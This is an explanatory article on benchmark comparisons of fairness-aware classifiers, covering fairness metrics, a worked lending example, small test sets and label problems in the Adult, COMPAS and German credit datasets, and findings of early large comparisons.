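# Benchmark comparisons of fairness-aware classifiers and the small test sets behind them

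## What does a benchmark of fairness-aware classifiers compare?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". A fairness-aware classifier is one trained or adjusted to reduce differences in outcomes or errors between demographic groups. Research on them grew out of worries about lending, hiring and criminal sentencing, where a model that learns from past decisions can reproduce past discrimination. A benchmark runs many of these classifiers on the same datasets and reports how often each one's predictions are right and how much they differ between groups.

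The usual design goes back to *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018). Earlier researchers had often bundled data preparation with the code for their own method, then tested it under one or two measures. Readers could not tell whether a good result came from the method or from the data handling. Friedler and her co-authors gave every method the same prepared data and the same training and test split, and computed the same long list of measures for each.

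### One lending model, start to finish

A hypothetical lender has records on 1,500 past borrowers. Each record contains some features (income, payment history and loan amount), a sensitive attribute, which defines the groups (here, sex), and a label for the outcome (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if they defaulted). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses nearly the same example, with race as the sensitive attribute.

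Someone then has to prepare the data, and the choices are less innocent than they sound. Friedler and colleagues deleted records with missing values from a census dataset. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, fill the holes by default, with the median for numbers and a placeholder for categories. Many methods accept only two groups, so benchmarks often merge every group but one into a single "other". (Papers tend to call this whole stage preprocessing, which is unfortunate, because the same word names one kind of fairness intervention.)

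The lender then splits its records, putting 900 into a training set, 300 into a calibration set for tuning, and 300 into a test split used only to measure the finished model. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) used the same 60/20/20 proportions. Friedler and colleagues used two thirds for training and one third for testing.

The lender trains a base model, meaning an ordinary learning algorithm with no fairness intervention; logistic regression is a common choice. It produces a score between 0 and 1 for each borrower's chance of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. On the 300 people in the test split, the decisions come out like this:

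| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 112 | 42 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 28 | 18 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 18 | 6 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 42 | 34 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The model is right about 230 of 300 people, an accuracy of 76.7%. Its accuracy is similar for men (77%) and women (76%), so accuracy alone gives little sign of a problem.

A benchmark repeats this run for every method, dataset and sensitive attribute, and usually compares each method with the base model. Simson and colleagues tested seven fairness interventions and a plain baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, five times each, training 5,440 models in total.

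### Four metrics, and the people behind each

Three rates, each computed separately for men and for women, are enough to build the standard metrics. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model approves, Y = 1 when the borrower repaid, and A for the group:

- approval rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | A)
- true positive rate (TPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), the share approved among those who repaid
- false positive rate (FPR) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), the share approved among those who defaulted

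A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in some such rate.

| Metric | Formula | Lender's value | People who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | approval rate of men − approval rate of women | 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17 | all 300 |
| Disparate impact ratio | approval rate of women ÷ approval rate of men | 0.48 ÷ 0.65 = 0.74 | all 300 |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR of men − TPR of women | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 | 140 men and 60 women who repaid |
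| Equalized odds difference | the larger of the absolute gaps in TPR and FPR | larger of 0.10 and 0.15 = 0.15 | the 200 who repaid for one gap, the 100 who defaulted for the other |

The last column usually gets less attention in papers than it deserves. The test split has 300 people, but the women's true positive rate is calculated from 60 of them and the women's false positive rate from 40. If the model had approved six more of the women who repaid, the equal opportunity difference would be exactly zero.

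The disparate impact ratio is popular because of American employment guidelines. Agarwal and colleagues cite the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio of 0.74 is below that threshold.

Researchers have long disagreed about which metric to use. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving creditworthy men and randomly chosen women at the same rate. A perfect model would also violate demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. In the lender's test split, 70% of the men and 60% of the women repaid, so a model that made no mistakes would have a demographic parity difference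 of 0.10 and an equalized odds difference of zero.

That argument assumes the labels are correct. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) starts from a case where they are not. An employment bureau has records of whom companies hired, but those companies had favoured white men for board positions for years. A true positive rate computed on those records counts only people whom a biased process had already picked, so a metric that ignores the label has some merit for such data.

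"Positive" means the label coded as 1, which may be a bad outcome. If 1 stands for rearrest, a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to be rearrested, and the equal opportunity difference covers only people who were actually rearrested.

The same name or abbreviation can also refer to different formulas. The documentation of Fairlearn, a widely used software library, defines the equalized odds difference as in the table above. Simson and colleagues print a formula under the same name that uses only the true positive rates, which would give the lender 0.10 instead of 0.15. They abbreviate it EOD, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi use for the equal opportunity difference. The two papers also treat signs differently. Angelozzi and Arcolezi subtract the groups in a fixed order, so a gap can be negative, while Simson and colleagues subtract the smallest rate from the largest, so it cannot. Gaps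 of +0.05 and −0.05 on two test splits therefore average to zero under the signed definition and to 0.05 under the unsigned one.

### Where the methods intervene

Deleting the column for sex would help the lender less than one might hope, because other features carry much of the same information. Kamiran and Calders trained classifiers with and without that column. On US census data, the gap in positive predictions between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with the column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, removing the column reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9, which is still large. Fairness-aware methods therefore intervene more actively, and researchers group them by the stage at which they intervene.

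**Preprocessing** changes the training data. In reweighing, the method of Kamiran and Calders, every training record gets a weight that depends on its group a and its label y:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) ÷ P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Their worked example has ten job applicants, with four of five men hired and two of five women. Half the applicants are women and 60% were hired, so hired women would make up 30% of the data under independence. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Hired men get 0.75, rejected women 0.67, and the one rejected man 2. After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 60%. If the lender's training data have the same proportions as its test split, the correction is much milder, with weights of 1.11 for women who repaid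 and 0.83 for women who defaulted.

The weights balance the training data exactly but do not guarantee balanced predictions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on the weighted data is likely to discriminate less, and they leave the test data unaltered.

**In-processing** changes the training procedure. Ordinary training searches for the model with the smallest loss, a measure of its errors. One option, in the notation of Angelozzi and Arcolezi, is to add a penalty and minimize

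loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is a number that the developer picks. Suppose one candidate model has an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.17, and another an error of 0.24 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.237 and 0.245, and the more accurate model wins. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.305 and 0.265, and the fairer one does. In practice the gap itself is awkward to optimize, so some methods substitute a smoother mathematical stand-in, and what training minimizes is then not quite what the benchmark measures.

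The alternative is to constrain the gap by finding the model with the fewest errors among those whose gap is at most some tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a series of ordinary training problems. Each round increases the penalty for mistakes that widen a gap beyond its limit, retrains, and checks again. The result is a mixture of models, and the system draws one at random for each prediction. They also loosen every limit slightly because the rates in a finite training sample are only estimates.

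**Postprocessing** changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues approve a person whose score exceeds t(A), the cutoff for that person's group A, with one cutoff for men and another for women. Two fixed cutoffs are enough to equalize the true positive rates. Equalizing the false positive rates as well can require deciding at random for people whose scores fall between two cutoffs set for the same group.

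Suppose the lender lowers the women's cutoff until the true positive rates match on the calibration set. On the test split, the new cutoff admits five more women who repaid and eight more who defaulted. The women's true positive rate rises to 47 out of 60, and the equal opportunity difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02, not to zero, because the calibration set and the test split contain different people. The equalized odds difference falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and accuracy falls from 76.7% to 75.7%.

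These methods differ in when they need to know an applicant's sex. Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know it when making each decision, and to act on it. Reweighing and the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues need it only during training. A benchmark that ranks all the methods on one chart leaves out this difference, which could determine which method a real lender chooses.

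### The accuracy-fairness Pareto frontier

When a benchmark measures both accuracy and a fairness gap, there may be no single best classifier. The lender's original model gets 230 people right with an equalized odds difference of 0.15, while the version with separate cutoffs gets 227 right with a difference of 0.05, so the first is more accurate and the second is fairer. Suppose a reweighed model gets 225 right with a difference of 0.10. The version with separate cutoffs dominates it, meaning it is both more accurate and fairer, so nobody who cares only about these two numbers has a reason to pick the reweighed model.

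The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Most methods have a parameter, such as λ or the permitted gap, and varying it produces a curve of accuracy against unfairness. Cruz and Hardt (2023) compare methods by these curves in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. By this standard, one method is better than another if it is at least as accurate at every level of the gap and more accurate at some. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap, which a benchmark cannot determine.

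The distance between two models on such a chart can represent only a few people. The lender's percentage point of accuracy is three borrowers. With hundreds of models in the plot, some will reach the frontier because the test split happened to favor them. Cruz and Hardt partly guard against this by using separate validation data to choose which model to postprocess, and test data to compute the plotted results.

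### Why a measured gap moves

If the lender repeated the exercise with a new random split, the equal opportunity difference would probably not be 0.10 again. The computer shuffles the records before dividing them, so a new shuffle puts different people in the test split. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines the shuffle and any chance element in training, such as a neural network's starting values, so rerunning the same code with the same seed should reproduce the result.

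Test sampling error arises because the test split is a finite sample of people. If the lender tested the same finished model on 300 other borrowers from the same population, the measured gap would change. Each woman who repaid moves the women's true positive rate by 1.7 percentage points, and each woman who defaulted moves their false positive rate by 2.5 points.

Training variance is the change in the model when the lender retrains it on another sample or with another seed, even if the test split stays the same. The new model makes different decisions, and its true gap, the one it would show on an unlimited number of borrowers, may also differ. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews studies of deep learning in which changing only the seed caused large swings in measured fairness. In 2026 Angelozzi and Arcolezi, who used tabular data and 20 seeds,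 left the error ranges out of their charts to keep them readable because some methods varied so much.

Each new random split changes both the people in the training set and the people in the test set. Friedler and colleagues used ten such splits, and Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) used 100 in *Debiasing classifiers*. The spread of results across splits is informative, but it does not by itself show how much of the variation comes from an unstable method and how much from a small test set.

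A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would cover the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%, over many repetitions. The usual formula depends on the number of people used to calculate each rate. For the lender's equal opportunity difference of 0.10, it gives an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.23, so the data are compatible with a model that strongly favours men and with one that slightly favours women.

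Readers have to check which sources of variation an interval covers. If a researcher retrains a model with 20 seeds and tests it each time on the same 300 people, an interval computed across the seeds covers only training variance. With 2,000 seeds the interval would be very narrow, but the test set would still contain the same number of women.

The papers that supplied these metrics and methods mostly set aside sampling error in the test set. Hardt and colleagues assumed that, with reasonably balanced groups and labels, the necessary rates "can be estimated to very high accuracy from samples", and ignored the error afterwards. Kamiran and Calders assumed there would be enough data because they were working in data mining. That is reasonable for a bank with millions of customers, but the lender in this example has 60 women who repaid.

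## What do the standard datasets contain, and how small are their test sets?

Fairness researchers repeatedly use three public datasets. In the smallest, one of the rates behind the fairness gap is estimated from about 37 people, fewer than the hypothetical lender's 60 women who repaid.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) counts the datasets used in 558 articles on fairness from the main machine learning and fairness conferences between 2014 and June 2021. Adult, a file of American incomes, appeared in 118 of them. COMPAS, a file of defendants in Florida, appeared in 81, and German credit, a file of old bank loans, in 35. Only six other datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and more than 100 of the 226 datasets counted appeared just once. This concentration seems to have lasted, since Simson and colleagues complained in 2025 that studies still commonly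 rely on the same three. They assembled 44 datasets as an alternative.

### Where the records come from

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a US census survey. They donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets for testing algorithms. Each row describes one respondent. The features include education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours, and the label is 1 if the person's income was above $50,000 a year. Fairness researchers began using the dataset in 2009, partly because it includes sex, race and age.

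The Adult dataset's documentation never identified the exact census product the data came from. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) identified it by matching the columns against more than 400 candidate census variables. They then rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 people and each person's income in dollars. The underlying survey is good, since the Census Bureau trains and pays its interviewers. But Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived, and it is hard to think of anyone who needs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 from attributes such as marital status.

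COMPAS is a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom's journalists built a dataset in 2016 to test whether the score was biased. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They looked up each person's criminal record through April 1, 2016, matching by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases by hand, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

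Each row of COMPAS is a defendant, and the label is 1 if police arrested the person for a new offence within two years. Traffic tickets and missed court dates do not count. A second version of the file counts only arrests for violent crimes. The sensitive attributes are sex, age and race as classified by the sheriff's office. Journalists first used the data to audit one product, and their best-known finding was a gap in false positive rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Friedler and colleagues, like many others, instead used the file to train new classifiers that predict rearrest from criminal history and the current charge.

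German credit is older and covers loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Each of the 1,000 rows describes one borrower, with 20 features such as savings, the purpose of the loan and time in the current job. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract, which 700 did and 300 did not. Everyone in the file received a loan, so the data exclude applicants the bank turned away. The file includes age and appears to include sex.

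Some comparisons add the Ricci dataset, which has 118 rows. Each row describes a firefighter who took a promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2003. The exam results led to a US Supreme Court case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The sensitive attribute is race. The label is 1 if the firefighter's combined exam score reached 70, so a classifier given that score only has to learn the cutoff.

### How many people are in a test split

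*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) lists the size of each test split, which is one third of the usable rows. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers prepared the datasets for that paper with code from Friedler and colleagues. The last two columns below give the expected counts in a test split, calculated as a third of the counts in the whole file. The actual counts will vary slightly with the shuffle.

| Dataset and positive label | Rows published | Rows used | Test split | Smaller group in the test split | Of these, positive label |
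|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 30,162 | 10,054 | about 3,300 women | about 370 |
| COMPAS: rearrest | 7,214 | 6,167 | 2,056 | about 700 white defendants | about 270 |
| COMPAS: violent rearrest | 4,743 | 4,010 | 1,337 | about 490 white defendants | about 80 |
| German credit: kept to the contract | 1,000 | 1,000 | 334 | about 63 people aged 25 or under | about 37 |
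| Ricci: promotion | 118 | 118 | 40 | about 17 Black or Hispanic firefighters | about 5 |

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) provides the group counts for Adult and German credit. The Adult counts also use Ding and colleagues' finding that about 11% of women earned more than $50,000. The rearrest counts by race come from *Demo*, a walk-through of ProPublica's file in the documentation for Responsibly, a fairness software library. For violent rearrest, ProPublica reports a total of 652 people but doesn't break it down by race, so the figure of 80 assumes that white defendants had the average rate. For Ricci, the Supreme Court's 2009 opinion counts 50 Black and Hispanic candidates, 15 of whom passed.

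Adult's test split is smaller than it needs to be. UCI publishes the data as a training file of 32,561 people and a test file of 16,281. Friedler and colleagues didn't use the test file. They dropped 2,399 incomplete records from the training file and split the rest into training and test sets. Ji and colleagues did the same because they reused that code.

In the German credit test set, each of the 37 young borrowers who kept to the contract accounts for 2.7 percentage points of that group's true positive rate, and each of the about 27 who did not accounts for 3.7 points of its false positive rate. A measured gap can therefore be off by ten points or more by chance. Some researchers hold out only 20% of the data for testing, which would leave 38 young borrowers, 22 of whom kept to the contract.

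Even in the middle-sized files, dividing people into finer groups leaves few people in some of them. ProPublica's cleaned file of 6,172 defendants has 31 Asian and 11 Native American people, so an average test split would have about ten Asian and four Native American people. Such small counts are one reason benchmarks merge groups. Friedler and colleagues crossed race with sex, which leaves about 160 white women in the test split.

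### Adult's $50,000 cutoff

The median American income in 1994 was $26,000. According to Ding and colleagues, Adult's $50,000 cutoff was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicted every woman earned less than the cutoff would therefore be right about 89% of the time. Their logistic regression was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone. Classifiers are often less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups, but the pattern is reversed on Adult, largely because of the cutoff.

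Because their reconstruction has incomes in dollars, they could change the income cutoff. They tried cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000, and at each one trained a gradient-boosted decision tree, a model that adds up many small decision trees. They then applied one intervention of each kind. For preprocessing, they used learning fair representations (LFR), which re-encodes the data to hide group membership. For in-processing, they used the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues, and for postprocessing, they used Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds.

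Removing the demographic parity difference reduced accuracy much more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000. When constrained training enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference rose steadily with the cutoff. A benchmark at $50,000 will therefore make the method appear to lose little accuracy but do comparatively badly on equal opportunity, while one at $25,000 would give nearly the opposite impression. At the highest cutoffs, so few people had a positive label that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare methods on equal opportunity, even with 13,755 people in the test split.

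The income gap between men and women in a dataset also depends on who is included. KDD Census-Income comes from the same survey as Adult, in 1994 and 1995, and also has a $50,000 cutoff, but it includes children and defines income a little differently. Le Quy and colleagues found that 10.0% of its men and 2.5% of its women were above the cutoff, a gap of 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 20 points in Adult. A classifier that made no mistakes would have these gaps as its demographic parity differences.

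### The census-based replacements

Ding and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using Adult and offered folktables as a substitute. This software package builds datasets from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The package came with five prediction tasks, each available for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Who is included | People, 2018 |
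|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000 | over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | public health insurance | under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 |
| ACSMobility | same address as a year earlier | aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 |
| ACSEmployment | has a job | aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | commute longer than 20 minutes | over 16, employed | 1,466,648 |

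Test sets this large have little sampling error. On the national income task, an ordinary gradient-boosted tree had a demographic parity difference between white and Black people of 17.7 ± 0.2 percentage points. Group-specific thresholds reduced it to 0.3 ± 0.3. The German credit dataset is too small to measure a gap that precisely.

The same kind of model had a true positive rate 11.5 points higher for white people than for Black people on the 1994 reconstruction, and 14.8 points higher on the 2018 data, which had more than 30 times as many rows. The extra rows make the estimate more precise without reducing the gap.

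The state-by-state versions also let the researchers see how much results vary between populations, which a single file cannot show. Group-specific thresholds reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. Anyone using only Adult would have seen one result from that range, without knowing where in the range it fell.

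Using Folktables still involves awkward choices about the income cutoff and the filters. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can stand in for Adult, although by 2018 about 37% of the people in it were above that cutoff. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) examined the 2015 data for three states and found median incomes, after the default filters, of $36,000 in California, $45,000 in Connecticut and $31,100 in Utah, so the same cutoff selects a different part of the population in each state. Both the filters and the cutoff changed the shares of men and women above the cutoff, so a paper has to report both. The data are still entirely American, and the income task is about as contrived as Adult's.

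### A cutoff error in ProPublica's file

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year file of 7,214 people wrongly includes 998 defendants, all labeled as rearrested. ProPublica's records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed the later defendants who had no new arrest but kept those who did. Removing the 998 lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake had gone unnoticed through three years of heavy use.

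The correction's effect on a fairness gap depends on which gap is measured. The gaps below are calculated from his tables, which give the counts by race before and after the correction. A medium or high COMPAS score counts as a positive prediction.

| Black rate minus white rate, in percentage points | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Medium or high score (demographic parity difference) | 24.0 | 24.7 |
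| True positive rate (equal opportunity difference) | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| False positive rate | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Share of those scored medium or high who were rearrested | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it uses only people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. ProPublica's headline claim about false positives is therefore unaffected. The true positive rate hardly changes because the extra 998 people had similar scores to the other people with a new arrest (62% were medium or high, against 63%). The last row changes most in proportion because it includes people with and without a new arrest, and the error changed the ratio between them.

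That is reassuring about the COMPAS score, which existed before anyone built the file, but less so about benchmarks, whose classifiers learn from the file. A model trained on data with a 45% rearrest rate will usually predict rearrest for more people than one trained on data with a 36% rate, which can shift both error rates. Barenstein did not retrain any classifiers, so his numbers do not show how large these shifts are. Most benchmarks start from a smaller file of 6,172 people, which evidently has the same problem, since its rearrest rate is 45.5%.

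The violent-recidivism version has another defect, which Barenstein mentions only in a footnote. ProPublica's published file leaves out about 2,150 defendants whose new arrest was for a nonviolent offence, though they should count as negatives in that task. The false positive rate therefore covers only people with no new arrest of any kind, who are presumably the easiest to classify as low risk. Black defendants had more new arrests, so the omission probably removes a larger share of them, and the measured gap in false positive rates may well be too small.

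### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Even a corrected file would have a label that records arrests. This is a central objection in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), a critique by Bao, Zhou and colleagues of using criminal justice data as fairness benchmarks. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their complaints: the label does not measure what it is supposed to measure, no reliable record of actual offending exists to correct it, the race categories are poor, and racial bias affects the criminal histories used as features. The way the file selects people with labels adds another distortion.

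Uneven policing can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. In both groups, a classifier flags 70% of those who reoffend and 30% of those who do not, so its true equalized odds difference is zero. Police catch 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 60% in group B, regardless of the classifier's prediction.

In the data, group A has 680 people without a new arrest, of whom 600 did not reoffend and 80 reoffended but were never caught. The classifier flagged 180 of those who did not reoffend and 56 of those who were never caught, so its measured false positive rate is 34.7%. Group B has 760 people without a new arrest, and the classifier flagged 292 of them, a rate of 38.4%. The benchmark would therefore show a gap of 3.7 points when the true rates are equal, and group B, which is less heavily policed, would appear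 to be mistreated. Adjusting the classifier to close the measured gap would make the true rates unequal.

The true positive rates in this example stay equal only because arrest is assumed not to depend on the prediction. That assumption also fails if police concentrate on neighbourhoods where people have long arrest records and the classifier relies on those records. A larger test set would not help, because the added rows would have the same kind of label.

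The difference in arrest rates between groups also depends on how a benchmark groups people. In the counts from Responsibly, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of white defendants had a new arrest, a difference of 13.2 points. If a benchmark compares white defendants with everyone else, the difference falls to 9.7 points, because the merged group includes 509 Hispanic defendants and 343 in the category "other", who had lower rates than Black defendants. Papers can describe either comparison as "race on COMPAS".

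### Sex and sampling in German credit

Benchmarks that use German credit often compare 310 women with 690 men, but the file does not support this comparison. Marital status and sex share one column, and the original documentation assigns each code in it to only one sex. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data back to German-language sources and found that the documentation was wrong. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release that draws on her report, women who are or have been married share a code with single men, so the sex of those borrowers cannot be recovered. It is also unclear which code in the new table applies to widows.

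The supposed women are therefore a mixture, and some of the supposed men may be women. Let p be the share of men among the 310, and q the share of women among the 690. If the misfiled people resemble others of their own sex, then

measured gap = (1 − p − q) × true gap

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, a true gap of ten points would appear as five. If p + q exceeded 1, the gap would change sign. Nobody knows either number, and the assumption is doubtful anyway because all the misfiled men are single. Le Quy and colleagues report that 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men were bad credit risks, but that 7.5-point difference compares the borrowers under one code in the column with those under all the others. Fabris and colleagues found researchers still extracting sex from the column in 2021, two years after the correction.

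Other miscoded columns do less damage. The original documentation reverses the code for foreign workers, which implies that fewer than 5% of the borrowers in a southern German bank were German. This error doesn't change a classifier's predictions, because they don't depend on how a column is labeled. It does reverse the sign of any gap measured between foreign and German borrowers, though not its size.

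Age is the safer attribute, though the evidence for a gap is weaker than it looks. Le Quy and colleagues found that 42.1% of borrowers aged 25 or under were bad risks, against 27.2% of older ones. Kamiran and Calders introduced the cutoff at 25 and, according to Friedler and colleagues, chose it because it produced the most discrimination. Choosing a cutoff to maximize the difference in a sample of 1,000 people tends to exaggerate that difference. Friedler and colleagues also count 25-year-olds as adults, while Le Quy and colleagues count them as young.

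The bank's data also contain a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, because whoever assembled the sample deliberately included extra ones. This doesn't affect true and false positive rates, since each is calculated only on good or only on bad borrowers, but it does affect demographic parity. A classifier that made no mistakes would approve 72.8% of the older borrowers in the file and 57.9% of the younger, a gap of 14.9 points. If the sample includes bad loans at ten times their natural rate, correcting for that would raise the approval rates to 96.4% and 93.2% and reduce the gap to 3.2 points. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but UCI does describe the oversampling as heavy.

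### Why researchers keep using them

Researchers usually defend using the standard datasets by saying that it makes their results comparable with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* acknowledges the objections of Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS, because it extends a method whose earlier results were on COMPAS. It presents the results purely as a technical comparison and warns about the label. That seems a fair use, since a researcher who claims to improve on a published method ought to show the improvement on the data where the original method worked.

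Researchers also use these datasets because they are easy to access. The files are free and small, and major fairness libraries include Adult as a standard example. All three datasets contain a sensitive attribute and groups whose outcomes differ. Fabris and colleagues add that a familiar dataset reassures reviewers that the researcher did not make up the data to suit the algorithm.

Results on the same dataset are less comparable across papers than they seem. Beyond ProPublica's own filters, researchers have no standard way of preparing COMPAS, and papers use versions with 7,214, 6,172 or 6,167 people. Some Adult results come from the whole dataset and others from the training file alone. Two papers may therefore report fairness gaps on COMPAS or Adult for different sets of people, so comparing their numbers proves little. Comparing methods works when one study runs them all on identical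 data, and that data need not come from a well-known dataset.

Lack of access is also no longer much of a reason to use the old datasets. Folktables and the 44 datasets of Simson and colleagues are both free to download. Reproducing an old result still requires the old file, but researchers now have better choices for showing that a new method reduces unfairness.

Bao and colleagues advised against using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods, because conclusions drawn without the legal context could influence real debates about sentencing and bail. They suggested using well-designed simulations instead. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true gap and can check how close each method's measured gap comes to it, but the data contain only the biases that the designer thought to include.

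## What did the first large comparisons find?

Between 2018 and 2023, four research teams ran large comparisons of fairness-aware classifiers. None found a method that was best on every dataset. The teams disagreed about how stable the methods are and measured the loss of accuracy in ways that are hard to compare.

Friedler and colleagues posted their comparison in 2018 and published it at a conference in 2019. In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020) tested 28 pipelines, each a learning algorithm with or without a fairness intervention, on three real and four synthetic datasets. They worked for the credit bureau Experian and chose methods a company could readily use. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, posted as a preprint in 2021, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) tested 18 variants of 13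 methods on Adult, COMPAS and German credit. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined 17 methods with seven base models on five datasets. Their final version appeared in 2023. Simson and colleagues published a much broader comparison two years later, so the four described here are the large comparisons available up to 2023.

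### Four methods on identical data

Friedler and her co-authors picked four fairness-aware methods whose code was available. Feldman and co-authors' preprocessing method shifts the values of every feature until their distribution is the same in each group, and leaves the labels unchanged. The other three methods are in-processing. Calders and Verwer train a separate naive Bayes model for each group and adjust the two models until their rates of positive predictions are close. Naive Bayes is a simple model that treats the features as independent. Kamishima and co-authors add a fairness penalty to logistic regression. Zafar and co-authors limit the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary, as a proxy for the gap between groups in positive prediction rates.

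For comparison, the team ran four ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a decision tree and a support vector machine. They tested no postprocessing methods. They ran every method on the same ten random splits of each dataset. If a method had a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, they tried a range of values for it (21 for Feldman's method).

Friedler and colleagues also tested the methods on different encodings of the same data. One version kept all the racial categories, and another merged everyone outside the privileged group into a single category. Feldman's method combined with a support vector machine was consistently more accurate on the merged version, while its disparate impact ratio changed less. They suspected that adjusting features group by group destroys less information when the groups are larger. With other base models, accuracy was about the same either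 way. A researcher who tried only the support vector machine could therefore make the method look better or worse by choosing an encoding, and few papers at the time would have mentioned that choice.

The overall comparison used one sensitive attribute per dataset, sex for German credit and race for Adult, Ricci and both COMPAS files. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the rest on all five datasets. A method could fail this demanding standard and still be a sensible choice for a particular lender. But even on one dataset, it is hard to say which method is ahead, because the dots for a single method, one per split, are often far apart on the charts.

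### How much results moved between splits

To examine this spread, Friedler and her co-authors drew what they called a stability plot for Adult, with accuracy on one axis and the disparate impact ratio on the other. Each method is a rectangle centred on its average over the ten splits, and the rectangle's width and height equal the standard deviation along each axis. A small rectangle means the method performed about the same on every split.

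The rectangles make the results look steadier than they were. Each side is one standard deviation long, so it extends only half a standard deviation either way from the average. If the results follow a bell curve, about 38% of runs fall within that range on each axis and fewer fall within it on both, so most of a method's runs are outside its rectangle.

Zafar's method seemed to offer the best balance of fairness and accuracy for reducing the gap between men and women. However, its disparate impact ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. The variation grew when they combined race and sex into one attribute. All the methods were tested on the same ten splits, so a method whose results varied much more than the others' was probably unstable itself. Friedler and colleagues attributed the variation to changes in the training data, but each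 new split also changes which people are in the test set.

Islam and colleagues ran nearly the same check but found the opposite, that most methods varied little, with a few outliers. They also used the Adult dataset and ten random splits of two thirds to one third, and their 13 methods included those of Feldman and Zafar.

Neither team said how much variation it would consider large, and both published plots instead of standard deviations, so they may disagree partly over what the words mean. Friedler and her co-authors also searched over settings and used several base models, which could have added variation. Islam and her co-authors add that results were similar on the other datasets. That is hard to believe for German credit unless they count several points of variation as "low". With a third of that dataset held out, sampling error alone should move the equal opportunity difference between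 the sexes by four or five points from one split to the next.

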